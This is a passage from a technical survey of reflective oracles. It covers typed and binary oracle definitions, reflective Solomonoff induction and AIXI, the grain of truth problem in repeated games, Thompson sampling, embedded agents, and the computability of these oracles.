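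Suppose a striker can shoot left, centre or right, while a goalkeeper can dive or stay. If all five moves belong to one alphabet, the oracle might complete a player's strategy with the other player's moves. For example, if the goalkeeper's program returns "dive" with probability 2/3 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle could assign the remaining 1/3 to "left", leaving the goalkeeper's own moves with a total probability of only 2/3.

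Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a *typed* oracle. They divide the alphabet into types, here the striker's moves and the goalkeeper's moves, and require the cutoffs within each type to add up to 1. For the goalkeeper's program, "dive" now has a cutoff between 2/3 and 1, and the cutoff for "stay" is 1 minus that number. The program also has cutoffs for the striker's three moves, which can be any numbers from 0 to 1 that add up to 1, since the program never returns one of those moves. The symbol in a query determines which type the oracle uses, and the oracle treats any output of another type as missing.

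The existence proof needs only one more change. Each entry in the eval table becomes a tuple with one point from each type's simplex, and the set of these tuples is still compact and convex.

Giving each player a separate oracle is no simpler. The oracles would have to answer consistently about one another, so it isn't possible to settle one first and then build the others to match.

For example, suppose the oracles are O₁ and O₂, and each player has two moves, 0 and 1. The first player's program M₁ queries O₂ on whether M₂ returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and returns the answer. The second player's program M₂ queries O₁ on the same question about M₁, and returns the opposite of the answer. As in Matching Pennies, if O₂ always gives the same answer about M₂ and O₁'s answer about M₁ is right, then O₂'s answer is wrong.

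Having O₂ flip a fair coin does not guarantee that both oracles are right. M₁ then returns 1 exactly half the time, so any answer O₁ gives about it is right. But if O₁ always answers 1, M₂ always returns 0 and O₂ is wrong. Both oracles are right only if both flip fair coins, so we have to choose their answers together. A typed oracle does this by putting all the answers in one table.

Types are also useful for a single agent and its environment, where one type contains the actions and the other the percepts. An oracle that completes only actions can't fill in the output of an environment program that sometimes fails to produce a percept. According to Wyeth and colleagues, no program could then list all the environments the agent should consider. A typed oracle completes every program into a proper environment, so a list of all programs is enough.

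### Coding symbols as bits

The alternative is to keep the binary oracle and write each symbol as a string of bits, for example 0 for rock, 10 for paper and 11 for scissors. No code word is the beginning of another, so a reader always knows where a symbol ends. The code is also *complete*, meaning that every infinite stream of bits begins with one of the code words.

Completeness makes a separate condition on the sum unnecessary. Suppose we used 00, 01 and 10 instead and left 11 without a meaning. For a machine that never halts, the oracle could give all the probability to 11, and the three moves would again have probabilities (0, 0, 0).

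A machine that almost surely returns a symbol is easy to convert. To produce each bit, a program reruns the machine until it returns a symbol whose code word begins with the bits so far, then returns the next bit of that code word. Suppose the machine returns rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the code word for paper is 10. The first bit is 1 with probability 1/2. After a 1, the next bit is 0 with probability (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. Paper therefore gets probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, the same as in the original machine.

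If the machine may run forever, this conversion can lose probability, as rerunning a stream machine does, and the amount lost depends on the code. Suppose the machine returns scissors half the time and otherwise never halts. If the code word for scissors is 11, scissors could get a probability of only 1/4, whereas with the single bit 0 it would always get at least 1/2. Leike and colleagues avoid the conversion because their environments are already machines that produce the next bit.

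The correction used for multi-bit oracles, which divides by the probability that the oracle has given the bits so far, also works here. Each move then gets at least its true probability, and the three probabilities add up to 1 because the code is complete.

The same argument applies to any finite alphabet. A program with a single-bit oracle can therefore answer every query as a finite-alphabet oracle would, as long as it also translates the machines' own oracle calls. To simulate a typed oracle, the program uses a separate complete code for each type and writes nothing if a machine returns a symbol of the wrong type.

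The simulation also works in the other direction. To query a finite-alphabet oracle about a machine that returns a bit, a program can use a version of the machine that returns rock instead of 1 and paper instead of 0. The cutoff for rock is at least the probability of a 1 and at most 1 minus the probability of a 0, as a step oracle requires. These bounds hold even if the oracle assigns some of the probability of missing output to scissors. So neither kind of oracle is more powerful, although a simulation may fill in missing outputs differently.

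### Choosing among three actions

A larger alphabet does not let an agent find its best action with a single query. Suppose a machine returns each action with a probability that increases with its expected utility. With two actions, the better one has probability above 1/2. With three, the highest probability can be anywhere above 1/3. If the probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, a threshold that separates the best action from the others must be at least 0.35 and below 0.40. If they are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, it must be at least 0.45 and below 0.50, so no fixed threshold works in both cases.

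Wyeth and colleagues therefore still have their agents compare actions two at a time. As long as the agents' world program always halts, the earlier equilibrium results for one-shot games carry over.

Later work still uses the binary version. Kusum considers only sequences of bits and says that the results extend to finite alphabets. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also uses a binary oracle, although its agents predict their own actions as well as their percepts.

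## Prediction and play over unlimited time

Players in a repeated game can learn how their opponents behave, but they need a prior that covers every program an opponent might run, including programs that may not halt. The one-shot theorems require the oracle to be right about only a few queries, while learning relies on its answers about infinitely many machines.

### A predictor that can model itself

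Solomonoff induction needs the next bit from every program, but some programs run forever without producing one. A halting oracle would keep the induction from getting stuck on those programs, but it would bring back the earlier regress.

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, use next-bit machines with a reflective oracle as the hypotheses. They totalize each machine, so that it almost surely returns a bit. To forecast the bit after a history x, their predictor works as follows:

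1. Draw a machine at random according to the prior weights.
2. Accept it with the probability that it would have produced x. Otherwise, go back to step 1.
3. Run the accepted machine on x and return its next bit.

This method, called *rejection sampling*, gives the same forecast as Bayes' rule. Suppose there are only two hypotheses with equal weight, a fair coin and a machine that always returns 1. After the history 11, the predictor accepts the coin a quarter of the time and the other machine every time. An accepted machine is therefore the coin with probability 1/5, and the next bit is 1 with probability 1/5 × 1/2 + 4/5 = 9/10.

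The predictor is itself a next-bit machine that almost surely returns a bit, so its own hypotheses can call it. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor state that its forecasts converge to the true probabilities in every environment that a program with the oracle can generate. This is because the predictor gives every string at least w times its true probability, where w is the prior weight of the true environment. Define a predictor's loss on each bit as −log₂ of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. Over the whole infinite sequence, the predictor's expected total loss is then at most log₂(1/w) more than that of someone who knows the environment.

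This holds even if the environment always outputs the bit that the predictor considers less likely. Whenever the forecast is not exactly 1/2, that bit is certain to occur, so the predictor's base-2 log loss is greater than 1. If the environment has weight 2^(−100), the expected number of such forecasts is therefore less than 100. After finitely many steps, the forecast is always exactly 1/2.

The oracle can produce this exact tie because the environment is one of the hypotheses. Suppose the environment has 80% of the weight after some history, and the remaining hypotheses together forecast a 1 with probability 0.7. If the oracle's answer makes the environment return 1 with probability 0.45, the overall forecast is

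0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.5.

The forecast is then tied, so the oracle may answer at random in just this way.

Reflective AIXI uses the same kind of mixture to choose actions. Its hypotheses include worlds that contain other reflective AIXIs, and if it learns that it is in such a world, it roughly plays a Nash equilibrium. The 2015 paper stated without proof that a program with the oracle can act optimally in any environment of this class, and Leike and colleagues later proved it.

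### Weights that can only be approximated from below

Solomonoff induction usually gives a machine the weight 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that prints the machine's code. A computer can search for shorter and shorter programs, but it can't generally determine when it has found the shortest. It can therefore approximate the weights from below, but can't generally determine how close the approximation is. The weights add up to less than 1.

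Wyeth and colleagues, and a comment under *single bit reflective oracles are enough*, point out that rejection sampling doesn't work with such weights. Suppose the weights add up to 0.9. Each time the predictor draws a machine, it has a one-tenth chance of running forever. After 20 fair coin tosses, an attempt might produce an acceptable machine with probability only about 2^(−20), so the predictor returns an answer in slightly fewer than 1 in 100,000 forecasts. In the rest it runs forever, and the oracle can fill in the result arbitrarily.

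If the weights added up to 1, a program could raise its lower bounds until they added up to more than 1 − ε, and every weight would then be within ε of its bound. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 doesn't help, because it requires dividing by their total, which a computer can also approximate only from below.

The 2016 construction, once properly formalized, avoids the problem by dividing by the completed probability of the history, as in the simulation of multi-bit oracles. Let Mᵢ(x) be the probability that the i-th completed machine produces x, and let wᵢ be its weight. The mixture is a machine Q that returns the bit b after x with probability

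(w₁M₁(xb) + w₂M₂(xb) + …) / Q̄(x),

where Q̄ is the oracle's completion of Q. Multiplying this by Q̄(x) shows that Q̄(xb) is at least the weighted sum in the numerator. The completed mixture therefore gives every string at least wᵢ times the probability that machine i does. However long the string, the weights that are missing from the total cause no further loss.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that a simpler, computable prior is enough to make the forecasts converge. The Solomonoff weights matter for how much extra loss the predictor accumulates. Suppose the true environment's code is a million bits long but a 200-bit program can print it. With Solomonoff weights, the bound on the extra loss is about 200. With weights proportional to 4^(−n) for machines with n bits of code, the bound would be about two million.

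### The grain of truth problem

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players of a repeated game who know their own payoffs but not each other's strategies. Each player has a prior over the opponents' strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule and plays a best reply. Kalai and Lehrer proved that the players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium if each prior contains a grain of truth, meaning roughly that it gives positive weight to what the others actually do.

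It is hard to ensure that each player's prior includes the opponents' actual strategies, because the opponents are also playing best replies to their own priors. Adding a missing strategy to one player's prior may change that player's best reply, and the opponent's prior may leave out the new reply. Adding that reply to the opponent's prior may then change the opponent's best reply, and so on. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best replies to priors over that same class.

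Small classes of strategies that contain their own best replies are easy to find. Suppose that in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 3/4 each, mutual defection pays 1/4 each, and a lone defector gets 1 while the cooperator gets 0. One such class contains, for each round t, the strategy that cooperates until round t or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. A player who expects the opponent to defect soon does best to defect first and never cooperate again, which is also a strategy in the class. But Leike and colleagues point out that adding tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, creates best replies outside the class.

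The class of all strategies does not work either, because it is uncountable, so no prior can give positive weight to every member. The class of computable strategies is countable, but a best reply to a universal prior over it is generally not computable.

With a reflective oracle, we can take the class of all strategies that a program with the oracle can carry out. It contains its own best replies for three reasons:

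- *The class contains a mixture of its members.* We can list all the machines, let the oracle complete each into a strategy, and combine them into a machine like Q. Wyeth and colleagues call the completed mixture ζ.
- *A program can estimate the value of each action against ζ.* If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, everything after the first 44 rounds carries less than 1% of the total weight. Looking further ahead makes the estimate as precise as desired.
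- *A program can choose the best action.* It asks the oracle to compare the actions two at a time, as in a one-shot game, which also deals with exact ties.

The best reply to ζ is therefore in the class, and ζ gives it positive weight. Wyeth and colleagues prove this for any game in which a computer can approximate the outcome probabilities from below and estimate the discount weight remaining for future rounds.

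The oracle also provides equilibria for players who know one another's programs. Leike et al. and Wyeth et al. both prove that programs with the oracle can all play best replies to one another in a game that never ends. The replies are still best after histories that never occur in actual play, so the equilibrium is *subgame perfect*. This extends Theorem 4.1 from a single round to unlimited play.

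### Bayesian players in a known game

Leike and colleagues wrote in 2016 that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem immediately implies convergence for Bayesian players in a repeated game if every player knows the game and that the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 2016 paper, say that the earlier paper neither proved this nor constructed the required class of strategies. It defined a class of environments instead. They add that the players don't need to know that the others are Bayesian.

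Their own theorem has these conditions:

- The players repeat the same computable game forever, and each knows their own payoffs.
- Everyone sees everyone's moves.
- Each player believes that the opponents independently follow ζ, and plays a best reply to that belief.
- All the strategies use the same reflective oracle.

For every ε > 0, there is then almost surely a time after which the players' behaviour closely resembles an equilibrium in which no player could gain more than ε by switching strategies. In repeated Matching Pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round end up choosing heads and tails about equally often.

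These players randomise even though a Bayesian always has a deterministic best reply. A program with the oracle generally can't carry out that reply, because it can't detect exact ties and break them by a fixed rule. It has to use the oracle's answer, which may be random.

This is also how the class avoids John Nachbar's impossibility theorem. Nachbar proved that, for a wide range of repeated games, no class of strategies can satisfy four conditions at once. Players must learn to predict each other, and the class must allow simple changes such as renaming actions, contain approximate best replies, and satisfy *purity*. Purity requires that for every randomising strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that always picks an action the randomising one plays with more than some fixed probability.

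The oracle's class of strategies violates purity. Wyeth and colleagues list all the machines and define a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle about what machine t would do and then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so the new strategy is certain to act differently from it in the round that matches its place there.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved another impossibility result by adding a small random real number to each payoff. In Matching Pennies, the two actions then have equal value with probability zero, so rational players don't randomise and don't learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and doesn't allow arbitrary real payoffs. They add that the oracle can fill in missing outputs so that two actions have equal value.

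The reply removes the contradiction but limits the theorem. Programs with a given oracle can estimate only countably many numbers, so randomly perturbed payoffs almost surely fail the theorem's conditions. One could wait until the payoffs are drawn and then choose an oracle that encodes them, but then the players' shared oracle would contain information that is supposed to be private.

### Thompson sampling in an unknown game

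Bayesian players can fail to reach an equilibrium if they don't know the game. Leike and colleagues give an example in Matching Pennies in which one player repeats a fixed sequence and the other always shows the same side. If the sequence is heads, heads, tails and the other player always shows heads, the matching player wins two rounds out of three. The losing player could win every round by learning the other's pattern. But if each player's prior gives a very high probability that any change of strategy leads to a payoff of 0 forever, neither player deviates, and so neither learns that this belief is false. Both priors still contain a grain of truth, since they give some weight to the real game.

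*Thompson sampling* avoids this trap by exploring at random. The player draws one environment from its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a period, and then draws again. Each period lasts until discounting has reduced the weight of the remaining future to a small fraction of what it was at the start of the period. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a fraction of 1%, a period lasts 44 rounds. The fraction shrinks toward zero over time, so the periods grow longer.

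Leike and colleagues prove that if all players act this way, the probability that any given player plays within ε of a best reply tends to 1. Wyeth and colleagues give a fuller proof. The game must be computable, or computable with the oracle, and each player's prior must cover every environment that a program with the oracle can generate. The game need not repeat or let players see each other's moves, and the players need not know at first that they have opponents.

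The conclusion is in some ways weaker than the one for known games. The probability of a good reply tends to 1, but there may be no time after which the player always replies well. Players also needn't learn what would happen after moves that nobody makes. And the theorem compares a player only with the best that is still possible, so a player who falls into a permanent trap while exploring counts as playing optimally from then on.

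The prior must also meet a stricter condition, that its weights add up to 1 and that a program with the oracle can estimate them to any precision. The machine Q doesn't help, because it provides a mixture of environments, while Thompson sampling has to draw a particular one. Wyeth and colleagues consider letting the oracle complete each weight separately, but it is unclear whether the completed weights would add up to 1.

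### Agents that predict their own actions

All of these players treat their own actions as choices, not as something to predict. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* instead uses a single mixture over *universes*, which are programs that generate both the agent's actions and its percepts. Given everything that has happened, the agent predicts which percepts are likely to follow an action, so its own action can be evidence about other agents.

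Consider the same Prisoner's Dilemma against a program that may be a copy of the agent. Suppose the agent believes that, whatever it does, the other will do the same with probability c. Cooperating is then worth 3c/4, and defecting is worth

c/4 + (1 − c) = 1 − 3c/4.

Cooperating is better if c is greater than 2/3. The causal agents of Theorem 4.1 would defect whatever the value of c.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* requires the mixture to give positive probability to every finite history, to avoid the undefined forecasts in Taylor's problem with the $5 and the $10. A mixture that includes a universe of purely random bits automatically meets this requirement.

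The paper shows that agents with a shared reflective oracle can model universes that contain them. In the long run, with high probability, each agent plays a best reply to its own beliefs, and those beliefs are nearly right about what will happen. The paper calls this a *subjective correlated embedded equilibrium*. It is a much weaker condition than a Nash equilibrium because beliefs about actions that nobody takes can be badly wrong. The paper proves that any deterministic strategies form a subjective equilibrium under some beliefs. For example, twins in a subjective equilibrium might always cooperate, or always defect because each thinks cooperation would be disastrous.

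*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a similar agent that plans only one step ahead and predicts its later actions instead of planning them. This lets it learn that it doesn't always control what it does. In Wyeth's example, a robot cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its memory. Ordinary AIXI would keep entering those rooms, planning to behave properly, but the new agent can learn that it tends to misbehave there.

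The drawback is that the agent may not trust itself. Suppose it can stay on an island, which is worth 0.6, or jump into the water and swim to a better one, which is worth 1. Once in the water it could also choose to sink, which is worth 0. It is an excellent swimmer, but it jumps only if it believes the probability that it will then swim is greater than 0.6. If it starts out less confident, it never jumps and never learns that it would have swum.

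Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough confidence in its own future choices acts nearly optimally, but has since marked the theorem as broken. The proof fails because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't normally take. Wyeth suggests that cooperative oracles might repair the result but doubts that it is true as stated. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves convergence for agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead, but only under a condition that rules out this kind of mistake. It reports that Solomonoff mixtures violate that condition.

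Using one joint mixture instead of separate mixtures for the agent and its environment makes surprisingly little difference. With a reflective oracle, a self-model and an environment model can be combined into one program that generates both actions and percepts, so the joint mixture gives that program positive weight. Conversely, the joint mixture's forecasts of actions and of percepts are hypotheses in the two separate mixtures. Wyeth concludes that the two approaches assign every history the same probability up to a constant factor. The constant may be large, so the agents could still choose differently for a long time.

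### Which results depend on the definition

None of these theorems needs the step property, which only simplifies the proofs. With a general oracle, a program can search for the totalized machine's probability instead of the original's, and that search has only one possible limit. Leike and colleagues use general oracles throughout, and Wyeth and colleagues confirm in an appendix that a program can still estimate the completed probabilities with them.

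The theorems don't need larger alphabets either, because a complete code can turn actions and percepts into bits. Wyeth and colleagues see no serious difficulty in this, though the algorithms then have to work bit by bit. They rely on the step property for the larger alphabets they use.

For unknown games, the oracle must complete percepts as well as actions. A typed oracle does this, and a binary oracle can too, because a program can determine from a bit's position whether the bit belongs to an action or a percept.

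The shared oracle, by contrast, is essential to the convergence proofs. Suppose an opponent's oracle encodes an infinite sequence of moves that no program can compute with the player's oracle, and the opponent plays that sequence. If the player's mixture gave the whole sequence positive probability, one could compute the sequence from the mixture. The mixture must therefore give it probability zero, so the player's prior has no grain of truth.

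### The reflective universal inductor

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also proposes the *reflective universal inductor* (RUI) oracle, which answers queries about a mixture of machines instead of about individual machines. Given a history h, a bit b and a threshold p, it answers whether the mixture gives b a probability greater than p after h. The machines in the mixture use the same oracle. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random.

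Unlike a reflective oracle, the RUI oracle doesn't fill in missing output. Suppose a machine that never writes anything has a tenth of the weight in the mixture. With a reflective oracle, the completed version of this machine could add anything from 0 to 0.1 to the predicted probability that the first bit is 1. With the RUI oracle, the machine adds nothing, as in ordinary Solomonoff induction. Both mixtures have the same convergence guarantees for environments that never stop producing output.

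In return, before each output bit, a machine must compute a limit on its oracle calls without using the oracle, and then stay within that limit. This excludes the earlier machine S, which keeps calling the oracle until it receives a 0. It also ensures that the probability of each output string varies continuously with the oracle's answer probabilities. Under this restriction, the paper proves that an RUI oracle exists for every prior that a computer can approximate from below and that gives every machine positive weight.

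The limit on calls rules out optimal planning over an infinite future, so agents with this oracle plan a finite number of steps ahead. They must also share a prior, whereas agents with a reflective oracle can have different priors. It is unclear whether a given prior determines a unique mixture.

An RUI oracle can be strictly harder to simulate than a reflective oracle. Take a prior whose weights are computable and sum to 1, and let A be the probability that the mixture writes at least one bit. A program can compute A to any precision by querying the RUI oracle. It can also estimate how much of A comes from machines that have already written a bit, by running more and more machines for longer and longer, many times each.

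For any ordinary program, the mixture includes a machine that runs it and then writes a bit. If this machine has weight w, we can tell whether the program halts once less than w of A is left to account for. By then the program has either halted or never will, because halting later would add w to the total. The estimates involve sampling, but the chance of error can be made as small as desired. The machines in the mixture can't use this procedure themselves, because they can't compute in advance how many calls it will take.

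No program with access to a limit-computable reflective oracle can solve the halting problem in this way. If a program could solve it with a small chance of error, querying the oracle about that program at threshold 1/2 would always give the right answer, which Leike and colleagues' proof rules out. Such a reflective oracle therefore can't simulate this RUI oracle.

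## How hard each kind of oracle is to compute

Leike and colleagues proved that a limit-computable reflective oracle exists by describing a search that converges to one.

### A search through partial oracles

The queries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A *k-partial oracle* is a table with an answer probability for each of the first k queries, and each probability must be a multiple of 2^(−k). For k = 3, for example, a table has three entries, each a multiple of 1/8. There are finitely many tables for each k, although there are already about 10³⁰ for k = 10.

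To test a table, a program runs the machines in the first k queries with the table in place of the oracle. It goes through every possible sequence of coin tosses and adds up the probability of each output, under three rules:

- A machine stops after k steps.
- A machine stops if it sends a query that is not yet on the list.
- If a machine sends a query whose entry is v, it receives a 1 with probability v − 2^(−k) and a 0 with probability 1 − v − 2^(−k), where a negative number counts as 0. Otherwise it stops.

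A machine that stops in one of these ways returns nothing. The rules can only remove output, so the totals are lower bounds on the true probabilities for every oracle whose answer probabilities are within 2^(−k) of the table. The table fails if the lower bound on the probability that M returns 1 is above p but the entry for (M, p) is not 1. It also fails if the lower bound on the probability that M returns 0 is above 1 − p but the entry is not 0.

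Suppose k is large enough for the liar machine L to finish and for (L, 1/2) to be on the list. If its entry is v, L returns 1 with probability at least 1 − v − 2^(−k) and 0 with probability at least v − 2^(−k). The table fails if v differs from 1/2 by more than 2^(−k). At level 3 the possible entries are 3/8, 1/2 and 5/8, and by level 10 the entry must be within 0.001 of 1/2.

The search moves from a table at level k to one at level k + 1 that passes the test and changes no old entry by more than 2^(−(k+1)). If no such table exists, the search backtracks.

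The search never runs out of tables to try, because a reflective oracle exists. Rounding that oracle's answers to the nearest multiple of 2^(−k) gives a table that passes at each level k, and these tables form an infinite path. A branch with no infinite path contains only finitely many tables, so the search exhausts it and leaves. The choice at each level therefore eventually stops changing. After that, an entry at level k can move by at most 2^(−k) in total over all later levels, so the entries converge. Nobody can tell at any stage whether the search will have to leave its current branch.

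The limit is a reflective oracle. As k increases, the machines run longer, the list of queries grows and the margins shrink, so the lower bounds rise to the true probabilities. If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, the lower bound eventually exceeds p, and every table from then on has a 1 for (M, p). The method works because a finite computation can detect any violation of the two-sided rule.

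The 2016 paper defines the margin at level k as 2^(−(k+1)), but its proof uses 2^(−k). The defined margin is too small. With it, an entry of 1/2 at level 2 gives a machine a 1 with probability 1/2 − 1/8 = 3/8. At level 3 the entry can fall to 3/8 and the margin is 1/16, so the probability can fall to 5/16, and the 3/8 from level 2 is not a reliable lower bound. Wyeth and colleagues use 2^(−k) throughout, which gives 1/4 at both levels.

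### Between computable and the halting problem

No reflective oracle is computable. If one were, a machine could estimate, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle answers 1 about that same machine at threshold 1/2, and then return the less likely answer. The machine would be deterministic, so the oracle would have to answer with the machine's actual output with certainty, but the machine would return the opposite of that answer.

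Leike and colleagues use the same trick to show that no single program can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle. If one could, it would work with a limit-computable reflective oracle O, and querying O about this program at threshold 1/2 would always give the right answer about halting. A machine could use those answers to find the limit of any converging sequence of guesses. Because O is limit-computable, the machine could find O's answer probability for a query about itself and do the opposite, which contradicts O being reflective.

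The *low basis theorem* from computability theory gives a stronger result. Every infinite tree like this one, in which a computer can test each node and list its branches, has a path that is *low*, meaning that the halting problem for programs that can read the path is no harder than the ordinary halting problem. Some reflective oracle is therefore low, which makes it strictly weaker than a halting oracle, because the halting problem for programs with a halting oracle is harder than the ordinary one.

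With a limit-computable oracle, everything the players do is also limit-computable. In any computable game, this includes the subgame-perfect strategies for unlimited play and the Thompson sampling strategies that converge to equilibrium. Leike and colleagues point out that optimal strategies are not, in general, limit-computable for environments that a computer can only approximate from below.

### Step oracles and larger alphabets

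The basic search produces a general oracle. To get a step oracle for any finite alphabet, Wyeth and colleagues add further conditions to the test:

- For each machine and symbol, the entries never increase as the threshold rises, and at most one of them is something other than 0 or 1.
- For each machine, take the lowest threshold with entry 0 for each symbol, or 1 if there is none. These thresholds add up to at least 1.
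- For each machine, take the highest threshold with entry 1 for each symbol, or 0 if there is none. These thresholds add up to at most 1.

Suppose that, for a machine that never halts, a table answers 0 for each of rock, paper and scissors at threshold 1/4. Each cutoff would then be at most 1/4, so their sum would be at most 3/4, and the table fails. As more thresholds are added to the list, the two sums approach the sum of the cutoffs, which must be 1 in the limit.

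A program with a limit-computable general oracle can use the earlier simulations to simulate a step, sampling, multi-bit or finite-alphabet oracle. Each of these definitions therefore also has a limit-computable example, and no new search is needed to find it.

### The oracle that recognises machines that halt

Call a machine *valid* if it almost surely returns 0 or 1 whichever oracle it uses. The always-0 oracle of late 2014 must answer 0 about every machine that isn't valid. The search can't enforce this requirement, because no finite run can show that a machine will never halt.

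One query is enough to find out whether a machine M is valid. Let M′ run M and return 1 once M returns a bit. If M is valid, M′ always returns 1, so the oracle answers 1 to (M′, 0). If M isn't valid, neither is M′, and the answer is 0.

Fallenstein sketched an argument that recognising valid machines is exactly as hard as deciding statements of the form "for every n there is an m such that R(n, m)", where a computer can check R for any given n and m. One such statement is that for every n there is a larger m such that m and m + 2 are both prime, which means that there are infinitely many twin primes.

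*From machines to statements.* M is valid if and only if for every n there is an m such that, with every oracle, M has probability below 2^(−n) of failing to return a bit within m steps. If this condition holds, M is valid. Suppose it fails for some n. Then for every m, some oracle gives M probability at least 2^(−n) of failing to return a bit within m steps. Some subsequence of these oracles' tables converges, entry by entry, to the table of an oracle O. In any fixed number of steps M can make only finitely many different queries, so its probability of failing to return a bit in that time varies continuously with the table. With O, this probability is therefore at least 2^(−n) for any number of steps, so M is not valid.

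A computer can check the condition approximately for any given n and m. The probability of failure is a polynomial in finitely many answer probabilities, so evaluating it on a fine enough grid gives its maximum to any precision. Small errors don't matter because the statement covers every n.

Fallenstein's sketch used fixed sequences of oracle answers instead of tables of probabilities, which makes the condition too strict. For example, a machine that repeats one query until it gets the same answer twice in a row almost surely halts with any oracle, but it runs forever on the fixed answers 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on.

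Given R, we can turn the statement into a machine that picks n ≥ 0 with probability 2^(−(n+1)), searches for an m such that R(n, m) holds, and returns 1 if it finds one. This machine never calls the oracle, and it is valid if and only if the statement is true.

An always-0 oracle can therefore decide every statement of this form. An ordinary halting oracle can only check one n at a time for a suitable m. A program could use it to try n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stop at the first n with no suitable m. To find out whether that program stops, we need a *double halting oracle*, which solves the halting problem for programs that use a halting oracle.

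It follows that no always-0 oracle is limit-computable. If one were, a program with a halting oracle could find the limits of its answers and decide all of these statements. They include the statement that a given program with a halting oracle runs forever. To see this, suppose each possible record of a halting run includes the number of steps for every program it lists as stopping. Then the given program runs forever exactly when every such record lists as never stopping some program that does stop after some number m of steps. Programs with a halting oracle could therefore solve their own halting problem, which the usual diagonal argument rules out.

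The 2014 definition is therefore strictly harder to satisfy than the later ones. A double halting oracle is almost enough. A program with one could enter 0 for every invalid machine and run the same search on the rest, and the search would converge to an always-0 oracle.

### Adding a double halting oracle

Fallenstein suggested that adding a double halting oracle to machines that use the later kind of oracle would make them as powerful as before. To test this by simulation, let H be a double halting oracle for ordinary programs, and let O be a reflective oracle for machines that can call both O and H. Such an O exists because the existence proof can treat a call to H as a deterministic step.

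A program with O and H can simulate an always-0 oracle. Given a query (M, p), it uses H to check whether M is valid. If not, it returns 0. Otherwise, it queries O about a version of M that translates its own oracle calls in the same way. This version almost surely returns a bit, so O's answer about it must be correct.

The reverse is less obvious. An always-0 oracle A can supply H's answers, but it answers 0 about any machine N that might run forever. We need a valid machine that carries the same information. Let V pick a whole number k ≥ 1 with probability 2^(−k) and ask A two questions about N:

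- Does N return 1 within k steps with probability greater than p?
- Does N return 0 within k steps with probability greater than 1 − p?

Both questions are about runs with a time limit, so a valid machine can represent each one. V returns 1 if only the answer to the question about 1 is yes, 0 if only the answer to the question about 0 is yes, and otherwise tosses a fair coin.

Suppose N returns 1 with probability greater than p. Then N returns 0 with probability less than 1 − p, so A never answers yes about 0. For all large enough k, A answers yes about 1, so V returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2. If N instead returns 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, then by the same reasoning V returns 1 with probability less than 1/2. A's answer to (V, 1/2) therefore satisfies the two-sided rule for (N, p). If we translate the machines' own calls as in the earlier simulations, A simulates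 a reflective oracle for machines that also use H.

Fallenstein's suggestion is therefore correct if the standard is simulation. Some reflective oracles already contain the answers of a double halting oracle, so the machines don't need a separate double halting oracle.

### Oracles that encode any distribution

Wyeth and colleagues show that a reflective oracle can encode any probability distribution μ over infinite bit sequences, however hard μ is to compute. Let T be a machine that reads a history of bits and then runs forever. For each history, let the oracle's cutoff for T be the probability under μ that the next bit is 1. These answers can't be wrong, because T never returns anything. T also makes no oracle calls, so part (ii) of the existence theorem extends the answers to a complete reflective oracle. A program with that oracle can find μ's probabilities by binary search.

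This is why some reflective oracles are not limit-computable. Let μ give probability 1 to a sequence of bits that is not limit-computable, such as the answers of a double halting oracle. If the reflective oracle's answers about T were limit-computable, the sequence would be too.

No single oracle encodes every distribution, and there is no strongest reflective oracle. Kusum's special predictor encodes every distribution computable with a given oracle O. Another reflective oracle can store that predictor in its answers about one machine that never halts, and can use its answers about a second such machine to store a distribution that is not computable with O. The new oracle is stronger than O because it can simulate O and also compute that distribution.

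At the other extreme, Wyeth and colleagues ask which distributions are computable with every reflective oracle. The search tree provides an answer: only those that an ordinary computer can approximate to any chosen precision. To see this, suppose that no computer can approximate μ in this way. Go through all the programs that might calculate μ from a path in the tree, and for each one discard some of the remaining paths:

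- If the program fails to produce some estimate on at least one path, keep only the paths on which it fails to produce that estimate.
- If it always produces its estimates but one of them is wrong on some path, keep only the paths on which it gives that same wrong estimate.

One of these must be possible. Otherwise, the program would give correct estimates on every remaining path, and a computer could approximate μ by exploring the tree until the estimates on all surviving branches agreed closely. This would contradict the fact that μ is not computable. By compactness, at least one path remains after we have dealt with every program, and μ is not computable with the reflective oracle that path defines.

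### Finite sets of queries

If only finitely many queries matter, a computer can find the answers. For closed and bounded sets of queries, one way is Fallenstein and colleagues' translation into a game. A more direct way is to guess, for each query, whether the machine's probability is above, below or equal to the threshold. The oracle's answer is then 1, 0 or an unknown number x, respectively. With n queries there are 3ⁿ combinations of guesses, and each gives a system of polynomial equations and inequalities that known algorithms can solve exactly. For the liar machine, the guesses "above" and "below" both lead to contradictions, while "equal" gives 1 − x = 1/2, so x = 1/2.

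This is enough for Theorem 4.1, which requires the oracle to be right about only one query per player. Agents can therefore use a computable table of answers to play an exact Nash equilibrium of any finite game with rational payoffs and two actions per player. Fallenstein pointed out that the game has to be much simpler than the players' computers, which would spend nearly all their time working out the oracle's answers.

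### Oracles for short-running machines

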